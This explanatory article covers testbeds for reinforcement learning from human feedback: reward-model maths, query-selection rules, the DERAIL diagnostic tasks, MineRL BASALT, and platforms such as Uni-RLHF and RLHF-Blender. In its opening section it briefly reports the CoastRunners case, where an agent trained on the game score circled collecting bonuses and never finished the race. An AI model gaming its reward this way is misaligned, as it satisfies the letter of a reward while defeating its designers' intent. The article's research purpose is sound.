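# Testbeds for reinforcement learning from human feedback: what they must provide and how their design affects results

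## What does an experiment on learning from human feedback consist of?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers use it when they cannot define good performance of a task in a formula or a program. Its best-known use is fine-tuning chatbots such as ChatGPT, but much of the early work used simulated robots and video games, and researchers built most platforms for comparing methods around such tasks. These platforms, or testbeds, consist of software and data for testing different methods on the same tasks, with the same source of feedback and the same scoring.

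In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, which may be a physics simulator, a game or the real world. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the rule that fixes the reward for each state and action is the reward function, $R(s,a)$. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define the return of a trajectory (a whole run of $H$ steps) as the sum of its rewards,

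$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}R(s_h,a_h),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a late reward counts than an early one. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, so whatever the designer wants from the agent has to be in $R$.

It is unclear what function would reward a household robot for being helpful, or a car for driving well through a busy city. A reward for final success alone may come too rarely for the agent to learn from it. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, and agents find ways to collect these without doing the task. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) cites the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent trained on the game's score learned to circle forever collecting bonus items and never finished the race. The paper attributes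 this kind of failure to the algorithm treating the reward function as a full definition of correct behaviour in every possible situation, when it is only evidence, possibly flawed, of what the designer wanted.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses a method that most later work follows. It collects a modest number of human judgements, learns a reward function from them, and trains the agent on that function. This takes less human time than having a person reward the agent directly, which is impractical because deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The method also doesn't require demonstrations, which few people can give for some tasks, such as walking with a robot that has many joints and a body unlike a human's.

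### The training loop

The agent acts under its current policy and produces trajectories. The program cuts short segments from these trajectories, one to two seconds long in the 2017 experiments, and shows them in pairs to a teacher, who may be a person or a program standing in for one. Each pair shown is a query, and the teacher picks the better segment, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". Supervised learning then fits a neural network, the reward model, to all the answers collected so far. The policy learner, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the policy to maximise the reward model's output in place of a reward from the environment. The updated policy produces new trajectories, which supply new queries, and the loop repeats. Its parts run asynchronously, so the agent does not have to wait for the teacher.

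Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores. They used clips because the reward model learned much more from comparing two clips than from comparing two still frames. Very short clips saved little time, since raters first needed a while to understand what they were looking at.

### From comparisons to a reward

To turn choices into numbers, the method needs an assumption about how a teacher's choice depends on reward. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model and $\sigma^1$, $\sigma^2$ for two segments, each a sequence of observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first is

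$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}.$$

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 5 over the first segment and 4 over the second. The formula then gives the probability that the teacher chooses the first segment as $e^5/(e^5+e^4)=1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73.

Fitting the reward model means changing its weights until such predictions agree with the recorded answers. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss,

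$$\mathrm{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)}\mu(1)\log\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]+\mu(2)\log\hat P[\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1],$$

where the minus sign applies to both terms and $\mu$ records the answer: all its weight on the chosen segment, or half on each for a tie. In the example, a teacher who picks the first segment adds $-\ln 0.73\approx 0.31$ to the loss, and one who picks the second adds about 1.31, so a surprising answer pulls harder on the weights. A tie pulls the two sums towards each other. "Can't tell" answers drop out of the data.

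Sums of 105 and 104 would give the same 0.73. Comparisons can identify differences in reward but never its absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the reward model's output to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before passing it to the policy learner. They also changed the formula slightly, on the assumption that a human answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 0.73 only to 0.71, but it has a larger effect when the two rewards are far apart. Without the change, the predicted chance of a wrong answer approaches zero as the gap in reward grows, whereas real people continue to press the wrong key at some steady rate.

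### What the experimenter has to fix

An experiment on learning from human feedback requires seven choices: the environment, the teacher, the rule for selecting queries, the feedback budget (how many queries, or how much of the teacher's time, a method may use), the reward model, the policy learner and the score. The table lists the choices made in the two halves of the 2017 work and in *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), an early testbed for learning from preferences. TRPO, A2C, SAC and PPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

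| Part | Christiano and colleagues, robotics | Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | eight simulated robot tasks | seven video games | two walking tasks, two robot-arm tasks |
| Teacher | mostly contractors; a program for comparison | contractors; a program for comparison | programs, some with built-in errors |
| Query selection | pairs on which three reward models disagree most | the same | several rules compared |
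| Feedback budget | 700 human answers | 5,500 human answers | varied |
| Reward model | small network with two hidden layers | image network reading four frames | neural network |
| Policy learner | TRPO | A2C | SAC or PPO |
| Score | return on the task's own reward | the same | return as a share of what the same learner earns on the true reward; success rate for the robot arm |

Each of these choices can affect the results. Christiano and colleagues found that selecting the pairs on which several reward models disagree, a method meant to save the teacher's time, did worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. Budgets differ by orders of magnitude, so a claim that a method needs little feedback is meaningful only if the budget is known. The navigation tasks in *PB²* (2025), for example, allow between 4 and 20 queries in all. The environment usually needs editing too. Many simulators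 end an episode when the robot falls over, which lets the agent learn that falling is bad without any feedback from the teacher. Christiano and colleagues removed these endings and blacked out the score display in the Atari games.

With 700 human answers per task, the agents came close to the ground-truth run (the same policy learner trained on the task's true reward) on all the robotics tasks. The Atari results were more mixed. Agents learned a good deal in most of the games, but with human feedback the method never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. By the paper's estimate, 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing in the same run. Each result with human teachers comes from a single training run, while the other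 curves average three or five runs, so small gaps between human and programmed teachers are weak evidence of a real difference.

### Online and offline learning

The loop above is online, meaning that the agent keeps acting while it learns and the teacher sees its newest behaviour. Christiano and colleagues tested removing that last feature by taking all the queries from the beginning of the run while the agent went on training, and performance was poor. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. The teacher's answers covered only the behaviour of an untrained agent, so as the policy improved, it reached situations that no teacher had judged and the reward model's predictions there were unreliable.

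In offline learning, the method generates no new behaviour and must learn both its reward model and its policy from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. It may still choose which recorded segments to ask about, as the method in *OPRIDE* (2026) does with budgets of up to 100 queries. Offline experiments are convenient for testbed builders because the segments never change, so people can label them once and every later method can reuse the answers. In online learning, by contrast, the feedback generally depends on the current policy, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. An offline experiment cannot test whether a method would recover from a mistaken reward model by trying new behaviour and having a teacher correct it.

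### The evaluation paradox

The last part, the score, is awkward because researchers develop these methods for tasks that have no reward function but mostly evaluate them on tasks that have one.

Christiano and colleagues describe two ways to judge an agent. In a quantitative evaluation, the experimenter takes a task with a known reward function, hides the function from the agent, and afterwards measures how much of that reward the agent earned. In a qualitative evaluation there is no reward function, so people look at the behaviour and decide whether it fits the goal. Christiano and colleagues note that the method would be useful in practice in this second case. In one of their qualitative experiments, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 queries, which took less than an hour of a person's time. But the researchers gave the feedback themselves, and the evidence consists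 of videos, which can't show whether another method would have produced a backflip 10% better.

A hidden reward settles such comparisons immediately, and the same function can answer the queries. *SENIOR* (2025), which is typical of recent practice, uses it this way and gives speed as the reason. In its simulated robot-arm tasks, a program reads the environment's reward and always prefers the segment that earned more. Lee and colleagues add that an experimenter can't access the reward function in a real person's head, and so has nothing to score against.

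The hidden reward stands in for what a person would want, but the two can differ. The standard robotics tasks penalise large torques (the turning forces at the joints), which a person watching a clip cannot see, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. On one walking task, they told the contractors to prefer a robot that stood upright, and the agent then earned more of the official reward than one trained on feedback from a program that read that reward directly. The difference helped in this case, but it can just as easily look like failure. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents trained on labels from people with agents trained on labels from a program. On the tasks' own measures, they average 75.5 and 78.6 respectively across seven datasets. The people may have made more mistakes, or they may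 have wanted something slightly different from what the benchmark counts, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

It is also unclear how much of a high score is due to the feedback. Shah and colleagues observe that in many Atari games an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so even agents driven only by curiosity, with no reward, tend to score well. *BEDD* (2023), which presents a dataset of human demonstrations and judgements in the video game Minecraft, similarly argues that human feedback is not critical for working out the task on most benchmarks in use.

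The alternative is to do without a hidden reward. Shah and colleagues designed four Minecraft tasks defined only by a description in English, one of which is to build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. Human raters watch videos of two agents and say which did better, and a rating system like those used to rank players turns these judgments into scores. This is much closer to the intended use, but every evaluation takes rater time, and the organisers concede that a second set of raters would not reproduce the exact numbers. These demands make it almost impractical to try dozens of variants in a week, which is probably why the hidden reward has remained the usual choice. It seems reasonable for early development, because if a method cannot recover a reward we know, we have little reason to trust it with one we don't. Success with a known reward is weaker evidence that the method will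 work on the tasks people want it for.

An ordinary reinforcement learning benchmark supplies an environment and a reward function, so anyone who downloads it can train an agent and report the return. A testbed for RLHF must hide the reward from the agent and supply a teacher instead. The teacher may be a program that computes feedback from the hidden reward, a stored set of feedback that people gave earlier about recorded behaviour, or an interface through which people give feedback live. This choice affects both what the agent can learn and what its score means, so the scores of two methods that used different teachers are not directly comparable, even if both ran in the same environment.

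## Why is one environment not enough to compare methods?

A method's score in one environment depends partly on how well it learns from feedback and partly on whether its other tendencies happen to suit that environment. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a suite of very small tasks designed to separate the two. The suite covers both RLHF and methods that learn from an expert's demonstrations, and the same software does well on one of its tasks and poorly on another.

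### Termination bias

The two tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, use the same three states. The agent begins in the first state, and any action takes it to the second. There it can go back to the first or move on to the third, which ends the episode. If it never moves on, the episode stops after ten steps. In EarlyTerm+ every step earns +1, so the best policy is to go back and forth between the first two states until the episode stops. In EarlyTerm− every step earns −1, so the best policy is to move to the third state as soon as possible.

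Freire and colleagues ran several methods on these tasks, including generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which learns from demonstrations. GAIL trains a neural network, the discriminator, to tell the agent's steps from the expert's, and it rewards the agent for steps that the discriminator classes as the expert's. If $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert, the reward can be $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, or $\log D$, which is always negative. Both rise with $D$, but they can lead to different behavior when an episode can end early, because many implementations wrongly give the final state a value of zero. Positive rewards then make continuing worth more than stopping, so the agent prolongs the episode, while negative rewards make it best for the agent to stop immediately.

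Three public implementations of GAIL were run on both tasks with 15 seeds each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The third matched the expert on EarlyTerm− and did worse than random on EarlyTerm+. A researcher who used only one task would wrongly conclude either that the third implementation was broken (from EarlyTerm+) or that it was the only one that worked (from EarlyTerm−). The sign of the reward apparently decided the outcome in all three.

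Using both tasks still leaves some room for error. The suite scales scores so that random behaviour gets 0 and the expert gets 1. Under the tasks' rules, an agent that leaves at once takes two steps, a random agent takes about four on average, and an agent that never leaves takes ten. Never leaving therefore scores about −3.3 on EarlyTerm−, while leaving at once scores about −0.3 on EarlyTerm+. A plain average of the two tasks would make an implementation that quits early look much better than one that never leaves, although their biases are equally arbitrary. Freire and colleagues cut off negative scores at −1, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

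Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. If a walking task ends when the robot falls over, a built-in bias towards long episodes is easy to mistake for skill at walking. Freire and colleagues call termination bias a major confounder wherever episodes vary in length.

The suite also includes a preference learner, an implementation of the method of Christiano and colleagues, with a program that answers the queries using the true reward. On the EarlyTerm tasks, some of its runs reached the expert's score and others were no better than random. This implementation compares segments of equal length, and in these tasks all such segments earn the same reward, so the answers contain no information. The reward model therefore keeps its random initial values. These sometimes happen to produce the right behaviour, so someone who ran the method once or twice could easily have reported a success.

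### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

Across the other tasks, the ranking of whole families of methods reverses. The table compares the preference learner with behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to copy the expert's action in each state.

| Task | What the agent must do | Behavioural cloning | Preference learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | follow a randomly drawn curve | close to random | does well |
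| Sort | put four numbers in order by swapping them | earns nothing | one version scores highest of all the methods that learn from demonstrations or comparisons |
| LargestSum | find which half of a list of 50 numbers has the larger sum | matches the expert | falls short of the expert |
| Branching | make ten correct choices in a row | does well | often fails to find the goal |
| InitShift | choose between two outcomes that the expert never visited | fails | succeeds |

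Branching and InitShift show why neither preference learning nor copying demonstrations can be the best method in every environment. In Branching, the agent makes ten choices between two options, and a single wrong choice leads to a dead end with no reward. An agent choosing at random reaches the goal once in 1,024 attempts on average. A preference learner must find the goal by itself, and more than once, before it can learn much from comparisons. A method that copies demonstrations doesn't have this problem, because the expert's demonstrations already include the route to the goal.

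InitShift is a small tree of left and right turns. The expert starts at the root and always turns right, towards the best outcome. The learner starts one level down on the left side, which no demonstration covers. There, turning left earns +1 and turning right earns −1. Methods that had learned from the expert to value the action "right" did worse than random. Only the preference learner succeeded, and the task is trivial for it because it can try both turns and have the teacher compare them.

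The demonstration methods had an advantage in these comparisons because they received 500,000 steps of optimal demonstrations, as many steps as the agent took in training. No human expert would supply that many for most tasks. The preference learner also had an advantage because its teacher never made mistakes. We therefore cannot use the table to decide which kind of feedback to collect from people, but it does show that the choice of task in a single-task benchmark can favour either family of methods.

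Changing a single setting within one environment can also change the result. In NoisyObs, the agent must reach the centre of a grid while observing its position alongside irrelevant random values. Freire and colleagues varied the number of irrelevant values from 5 to 500 and trained the preference learner with 24 seeds at each setting. The average return was higher with 50 values than with 5 or 500. With 5, results varied widely between runs, and with 500 even the best runs were poor. They suspect that some noise helps because it keeps the agent's behaviour varied, so the teacher sees a wider range of segments, while too much noise hides the reward. A benchmark that tested only 5 irrelevant values would have been misleading about how noise affects the method.

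### Rules for selecting queries

The best rule for selecting queries also changes with the task. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) compared random selection with four other rules on 16 offline tasks. A program answered the queries using the true reward, and each score was averaged over three seeds.

Two of the rules use an ensemble of seven reward models that differ in their random starting weights. The ensemble disagreement rule gives each pair of segments a score of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of models that predict the teacher will prefer the first segment. The score is 0 when the models all agree and about 0.245 when they split four to three. The rule selects the pair with the highest score for the teacher to compare.

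Information gain also takes account of how confident each model is:

$$I(\theta;Y\mid\mathcal D)=H(Y\mid\mathcal D)-\mathbb E_{\theta}\left[H(Y\mid\theta,\mathcal D)\right].$$

Here $Y$ is the teacher's answer, $\theta$ stands for a reward model's weights, $\mathcal D$ is the data so far, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is. The first term is the entropy of the models' average prediction, and the second is the average of their separate entropies. Suppose one model gives the first segment a 90% chance and another gives it 10%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.69, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.33, so the gain is 0.37. If both models predict 50%, the gain is zero. The answer is just as hard to predict, but the models do not differ about the reward, so the answer would not help to choose between them.

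The other two rules compute the same quantities from a single network run 30 times with randomly chosen parts switched off (dropout).

The next table shows scores for five of the 16 tasks, with the best score for each in bold. A score of 100 matches the ground-truth run, and 0 matches a random policy.

| Task | Random | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain | Dropout disagreement | Dropout information gain |
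|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Medium (steer a ball to a target) | 71.6 | **86.4** | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Flow-Merge (direct merging traffic) | **110.1** | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen-Complete (robot arm in a kitchen) | 79.6 | 105.0 | **158.8** | 48.5 | 65.4 |
| Kitchen-Partial (the same kitchen, other data) | 91.2 | 111.8 | 117.6 | **126.5** | 97.1 |
| HalfCheetah-Medium-Expert (running robot) | 111.4 | 91.0 | 112.8 | 86.0 | **113.9** |

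Each of the five rules comes first on at least one task, so an author could argue for any of them by picking the right task. The results are more consistent across the full set of 16 tasks than in these rows. Ensemble disagreement comes first on nine tasks and beats random selection on 14, though four of those wins are by less than two points. Shin and colleagues regard only five of the 16 tasks as suitable for the comparison, because on the rest an agent does nearly as well with a meaningless reward. They conclude that ensemble disagreement beat random selection on all five, but their own figures show it losing by 21 points on one of them, Flow-Merge.

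The evidence is too thin to conclude from the Maze2D-Medium and Flow-Merge rows that the change of environment reversed the result. Shin and colleagues also report the interquartile mean, which gives less weight to extreme runs (with three runs, the middle one counts for two thirds of the result). On this measure, the lead on Maze2D-Medium shrinks from 14.8 points to 0.8 (91.4 against 90.6), which suggests that one or two unusual runs produced most of the original gap. They do not give the interquartile mean for Flow-Merge, so we can't tell whether that gap would shrink too.

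The lead on Maze2D-Medium also depends on the policy learner. The scores in the table come from advantage-weighted regression, an offline algorithm that copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those with better outcomes. With the same environment and teacher but another standard offline algorithm, conservative Q-learning, ensemble disagreement scores 33.1 and random selection 41.1. Information gain from the ensemble rises from slightly below random to first place, with a score of 115.4. Shin and colleagues suggest that query rules and policy learners may interact in complex ways, which seems right given this change in ranking.

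The difference between the two rules disappears with human answers. Six people each labelled 100 pairs from Maze2D-Medium, and each rule then picked 15 of those. On the maze's score, where the ground-truth run gets 134.6, the average across users was 117.3 for disagreement and 119.8 for random selection. When Shin and colleagues pooled all 600 labels, the scores were 122.6 and 122.5. They attribute the lack of difference to the small pools, since 100 candidates include few informative queries to find. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is correct, the result also depends on the size of the pool.

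In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compared six rules for selecting queries, with ten runs each, but only in one of the testbed's four environments, Quadruped, where a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. The two rules based on uncertainty, one using ensemble disagreement and the other the entropy of a single model's prediction, were clearly better than uniform random selection. Rules that spread the queries over different kinds of behaviour did no better than random selection and took longer to compute. The supplement adds a second feedback budget, 1,000 queries as well as 2,000, but still uses only Quadruped. The ten runs make it more likely that the findings are true of Quadruped, but they don't show whether the findings hold for the robot-arm tasks.

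The good result for entropy is somewhat surprising. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that entropy is a poor guide in RLHF because it is highest for pairs whose segments are about equally good. Those pairs are the hardest for a person to judge, and they stay hard however much data the model has. Lee and colleagues tested part of this argument with a simulated teacher that declares a tie when two segments earn similar rewards. The uncertainty-based rules drew more ties, but the agents still ended with higher returns. On Quadruped, at least, the near-equal pairs were worth asking about. However, the simulated teacher answers them without effort, so the result is little evidence of how much effort they would take a person.

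The two works differ in more than their environments, so they are not a controlled comparison between them. Lee and colleagues trained online with up to 2,000 queries, while Shin and colleagues used recorded data and, on the mazes, about 15 queries. They also used different policy learners. Kaufmann and colleagues find that uncertainty-based rules often beat random selection in published comparisons, but that random selection is sometimes competitive and that which rule suits which domain is still an open question. Ensemble disagreement is therefore a sensible first choice, but anyone who adopts it for a new task should also test random selection on that task.

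### Choosing tasks for a suite

Adding environments helps only if they differ in ways that affect how methods compare. Sixteen walking tasks with similar robots would mostly test the same thing. Freire and colleagues propose three criteria for choosing tasks: isolation, parsimony and coverage.

Isolation means that each task tests one ability or one known fault. The RiskyPath task, for example, tests how a method handles chance. The agent can take a safe route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a reward from demonstrations, scores poorly because it assumes in effect that the expert can choose any outcome, including the shortcut's lucky one. A later version of the method corrects this assumption and does well. Since little else in the task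 could go wrong, the poor score can be traced to that assumption.

Parsimony means each task is as simple as its purpose allows. Simple tasks run fast, so Freire and colleagues could run every method with 15 seeds. In tasks with few states, they could also calculate a policy's expected return exactly, so luck in the final evaluation did not affect those scores.

A narrow task measures only the ability it targets, so a suite needs many such tasks to cover abilities ranging from exploration to robustness when conditions change. The hope is that a method that passes them all will also do well on general-purpose tasks.

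The weakest part of the argument is the hope that the suite's scores predict performance in a large environment. Freire and colleagues ran their methods only on the suite, so they have no evidence on how well they do. They compare the tasks to unit tests in software, which check one component at a time and are less realistic than a test of the whole program. Faults that are harmless alone may also cause problems together in a larger task. And because the designers drew on their own experience and on faults described in the literature, the suite is best at finding known problems.

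A low score may also come from a badly chosen learning rate rather than from the method, because Freire and colleagues left most settings at their defaults and did not tune them for each task. Diagnostic tasks are an easy way to find out that something is wrong, and the results often suggest what it is. They are much less useful for deciding which of two sound methods to use on a real robot. Lee and colleagues named the simplicity of these tasks as one difference between the earlier suite and *B-Pref*, which uses walking robots and robot arms.

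### The case for one rich world

Unlike the tasks compared so far, the Minecraft tasks in the MineRL BASALT competition, such as building a waterfall, have no reward function. Kaufmann and colleagues consider the competition a good benchmark for human feedback because a reward for such a task would be very hard to write by hand. The competition supplied human demonstrations to start from and let entrants use comparisons, corrections or any other kind of feedback. Entrants could also copy the demonstrations without using reinforcement learning.

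A single world like Minecraft can test things that a large collection of small tasks leaves out. An agent asked to make a scenic waterfall in Minecraft can do a huge number of things, most of them irrelevant to the task, so it has to learn from people what the task is. A bias towards long or short episodes is unlikely to produce a scenic waterfall by accident. Human judges can also penalise a result that fits the task description but misses its point.

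The main drawback is the time judges must spend. The *BEDD* dataset lets researchers reuse existing human judgements of agents, but someone still has to watch a new agent, because it behaves in new ways. This makes it hard to repeat training with 15 seeds and have people judge every run, so the experimenter is less protected against lucky runs like those Freire and colleagues found in the preference learner.

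Failures are also hard to interpret. An agent that builds no waterfall may not have learned the goal, or it may have learned the goal but lacked the skill to find a suitable cliff or use a bucket. If another entrant does better, the cause could be its feedback, its learning algorithm, the amount of demonstration data it used or some hand-written code. The freedom that makes the competition realistic also makes these causes hard to separate. A researcher could isolate them by changing one part at a time, but each change would require another round of human evaluation.

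Several tasks in one world also provide less variety than tasks in several worlds. All the BASALT tasks share the same blocky graphics, controls and physics, so a method with a good visual model of Minecraft could improve on all of them without being any better at using feedback. It therefore seems better to save BASALT for methods that have already passed simpler tests. If a method fails on a three-state task for a known reason, it is not worth a judge's time. BASALT can then test whether the methods that pass can also learn a task that nobody knows how to score automatically.

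## How is a testbed for many environments and kinds of feedback built?

A researcher testing a method in several environments needs to collect feedback in all of them. With seven environments and five kinds of feedback, a separate labelling program for each combination would mean writing 35 programs. A testbed avoids this by placing a common format between the environments and the kinds of feedback. Each environment then needs one piece of code that turns its behaviour into clips, and each kind of feedback needs one that turns a person's answers into stored labels, for a total of twelve.

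*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that supports many kinds of feedback. Its 59 tasks come from seven families of recorded data, including data from walking robots, robot hands, mazes, Atari games and driving.

### One query, from recording to policy

Suppose a researcher wants people to judge a four-legged "ant" robot as it looks for its way through a maze. The recordings come from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline learning that Uni-RLHF already supports. To add a new dataset, the researcher writes three functions: `load_datasets` reads the recordings, `sample` picks out segments, and `visualize` turns a segment into a video. `visualize` can take the most work to write because many recordings contain only joint angles and speeds, so the function has to set a simulator to each recorded state to produce an image.

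The query sampler chooses which segments people will see. It has four modes:

- Random sampling picks segments by chance.
- Disagreement sampling picks the pairs on which several reward models differ most, so it applies mainly to comparisons.
- Schedule sampling is for online learning. It favours recent behaviour, so that teachers don't spend their time on mistakes the agent no longer makes.
- Customised sampling uses any measure that the researcher supplies.

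Yuan and colleagues tested three samplers with 100 crowd answers each and three seeds. On a task with a one-legged hopping robot, disagreement sampling scored 63.3, entropy sampling (written as a custom measure) 44.5 and random sampling 42.8. They also report that disagreement sampling beat random sampling by 64.4 to 47.0 in an ant maze, but that result is doubtful. The maze figures for random and entropy sampling match two figures from the paper's main experiments to the second decimal, in both mean and spread, although those experiments used 2,000 answers and one of the two figures is for a different policy learner. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so one of the tables probably contains a copying error.

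After the sampler chooses a pair of clips, a server sends them to the annotator's web browser with a description of the task. For the ant, the instructions are to prefer a robot that walks normally over one that falls, stops or heads the wrong way, and otherwise to prefer the one closer to the target. The annotator clicks left, right or equal. The feedback translator converts the click into a label, attaches it to the two segments and saves it in a shared database, where many people can add answers at the same time.

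The reward model then learns from the stored answers by minimising the cross-entropy loss from the first section. In offline mode, the trained reward model assigns a reward to every recorded step, and an offline policy learner trains on the steps with these rewards. The two stages are separate, so a researcher can change one and keep the other. Yuan and colleagues, for example, used the same crowd labels to train three policy learners.

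### Storing different kinds of feedback

Uni-RLHF has a standard encoding for each of five kinds of feedback.

| Kind | What the annotator does | Stored label | What the label trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | picks the better of two segments | (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) for a tie | a reward model |
| Attribute | compares two segments on each of $k$ qualities, such as speed and stride | $k$ labels of the comparative kind | a model of each quality's strength, then a reward model |
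| Evaluative | rates one segment, for example as bad, average or good | a whole number from 0 to $n-1$ | a reward model |
| Visual | marks the objects that matter in an image | the corners of a box around each object | a map of important areas, which the policy receives as extra input |
| Keypoint | marks the important moments in a segment | a list of time steps | a predictor of the nearest key state, which the policy receives as extra input |

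Attribute labels need one more step before they can train a reward model. A network learns to give each segment a strength between 0 and 1 for each attribute. The user then sets a target, such as a speed of 0.9 and a body height of 0.5. A segment with strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 is 0.1 away from this target, and one with strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.4 away, so the program records the first as preferred. The reward model learns from these automatic comparisons. If the user later wants a slow walker, the same human labels can be reused, whereas ordinary comparisons would have to be collected again.

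Uni-RLHF stores all five kinds of feedback in one database, which makes them easy to manage, but they are not interchangeable. Visual and keypoint labels guide where the policy looks or where it goes next, and are not used to train a reward model. In a test on two mazes, keypoints raised an offline learner's score from 59.5 to 131.7 on one and from 97.1 to 150.6 on the other, with wide variation between the three seeds. The learner appears to have trained on the maze's own reward both with and without keypoints, so the gain suggests that keypoints help an agent find its way but does not show that they can replace a reward function.

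*RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more general format that can also hold demonstrations, and classifies feedback along six dimensions. The table shows how these apply to a comparison of two clips and to a demonstration in which a person steers the agent through a whole episode.

| Dimension | Possible values | The comparison | The demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | a state, a segment, an episode or the whole task | segment | episode |
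| Source of the behaviour | observed by the teacher or generated by the teacher | observed | generated |
| Reference | absolute or relative | relative | absolute |
| Level | particular instances or general features | instance | instance |
| Intent | to evaluate, instruct or describe, or none | evaluate | instruct |
| Expression | explicit, or implicit as in a glance | explicit | explicit |

A short grammar fixes the form of each record:

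$$\text{feedback}\rightarrow\langle\text{target or targets},\ \text{level},\ \text{information},\ \text{metadata}\rangle.$$

A target is an episode, a segment, a state or everything. The information is a score, an instruction (a policy or an action), a description (a highlighted region or an annotated state) or nothing. The metadata includes the time and the user's identity. Suppose user 7 prefers segment 31 to segment 12 and then gives a demonstration, which the system saves as episode 58. The two records could look like this:

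```
<{segment 12, segment 31}, instance, evaluate: ranks 2 and 1, (14:03:22, user 7)>
<episode 58, instance, instruct: the action in each state, (14:05:10, user 7)>
```

In Uni-RLHF the same comparison would be the triple $(\sigma^{12},\sigma^{31},(0,1))$.

The grammar has no field for two of the six dimensions, the source of the behaviour and the way the teacher expressed the feedback. Metz and colleagues point out that a person's demonstration does not come from the agent's policy and needs separate treatment. If the record for episode 58 doesn't include its source, a sampler could later show parts of the episode to teachers as the agent's own behaviour. An experimenter who uses this format should put the source in the metadata.

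### What each platform is for

RLHF-Blender is for studying the people who give feedback, and how the quality of their feedback depends on its kind, the task, the stage of training, and the teacher's personality, knowledge and effort. The experimenter can switch each feedback control on or off: a slider for ratings, drag and drop for rankings, a brush for marking parts of an image, and a control for replacing the agent's action at a chosen moment. A study could have the same people rate and rank the same episodes to see whether their answers agree. The software logs each anonymous user's actions separately, and can mix in clips with a known reward partway through a session to measure how a person's error rate changes. The design is plausible, but the 2023 paper describes a prototype that nobody had yet used in a large study.

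*SHARPIE* (Aydın, Godin-Dubois et al., 2025) is a platform for experiments in which several people and several agents interact. It wraps any environment that follows Gymnasium, the standard programming interface for reinforcement learning environments, and adds a web page for participants, channels for messages between people and agents, logging, and links to services that recruit participants. The paper lists eight intended uses. In one, a person and an agent hand control of a car back and forth. In another, an agent advises on how much water a dam should release, while an upstream village, a downstream village and the dam's operators want different things. A single hidden reward could not score that experiment fairly, because no one reward function represents all three groups. Aydın and colleagues planned to implement only some of the eight uses at first, so the list describes the platform's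 aims and may not match what it can do.

The "imitation" library supplies shared implementations of learning algorithms and reward networks, but it is not a platform for collecting feedback. RLHF-Blender uses the library's reward networks instead of adding new ones. Shared code avoids the kind of differences that Freire and colleagues found between three versions of GAIL.

The published descriptions don't make clear which of these projects still have active maintainers in 2026. Metz and colleagues described RLHF-Blender as under development in 2023, and Aydın and colleagues said the same of SHARPIE in 2025. RLHF-Blender's documentation lists support for Atari games, grid worlds and SafetyGym, but is undated. All these projects depend on outside libraries that change, so before choosing one, a researcher should check its latest release and try its example experiment on a current machine.

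### Live training and recorded data

In live training with Uni-RLHF, as in the loop of Christiano and colleagues, the agent keeps training while the annotators answer. The sampler copies segments from the agent's stored experience into a queue for the annotators. When enough new answers have arrived, the reward model trains again and recalculates the reward of all the stored experience.

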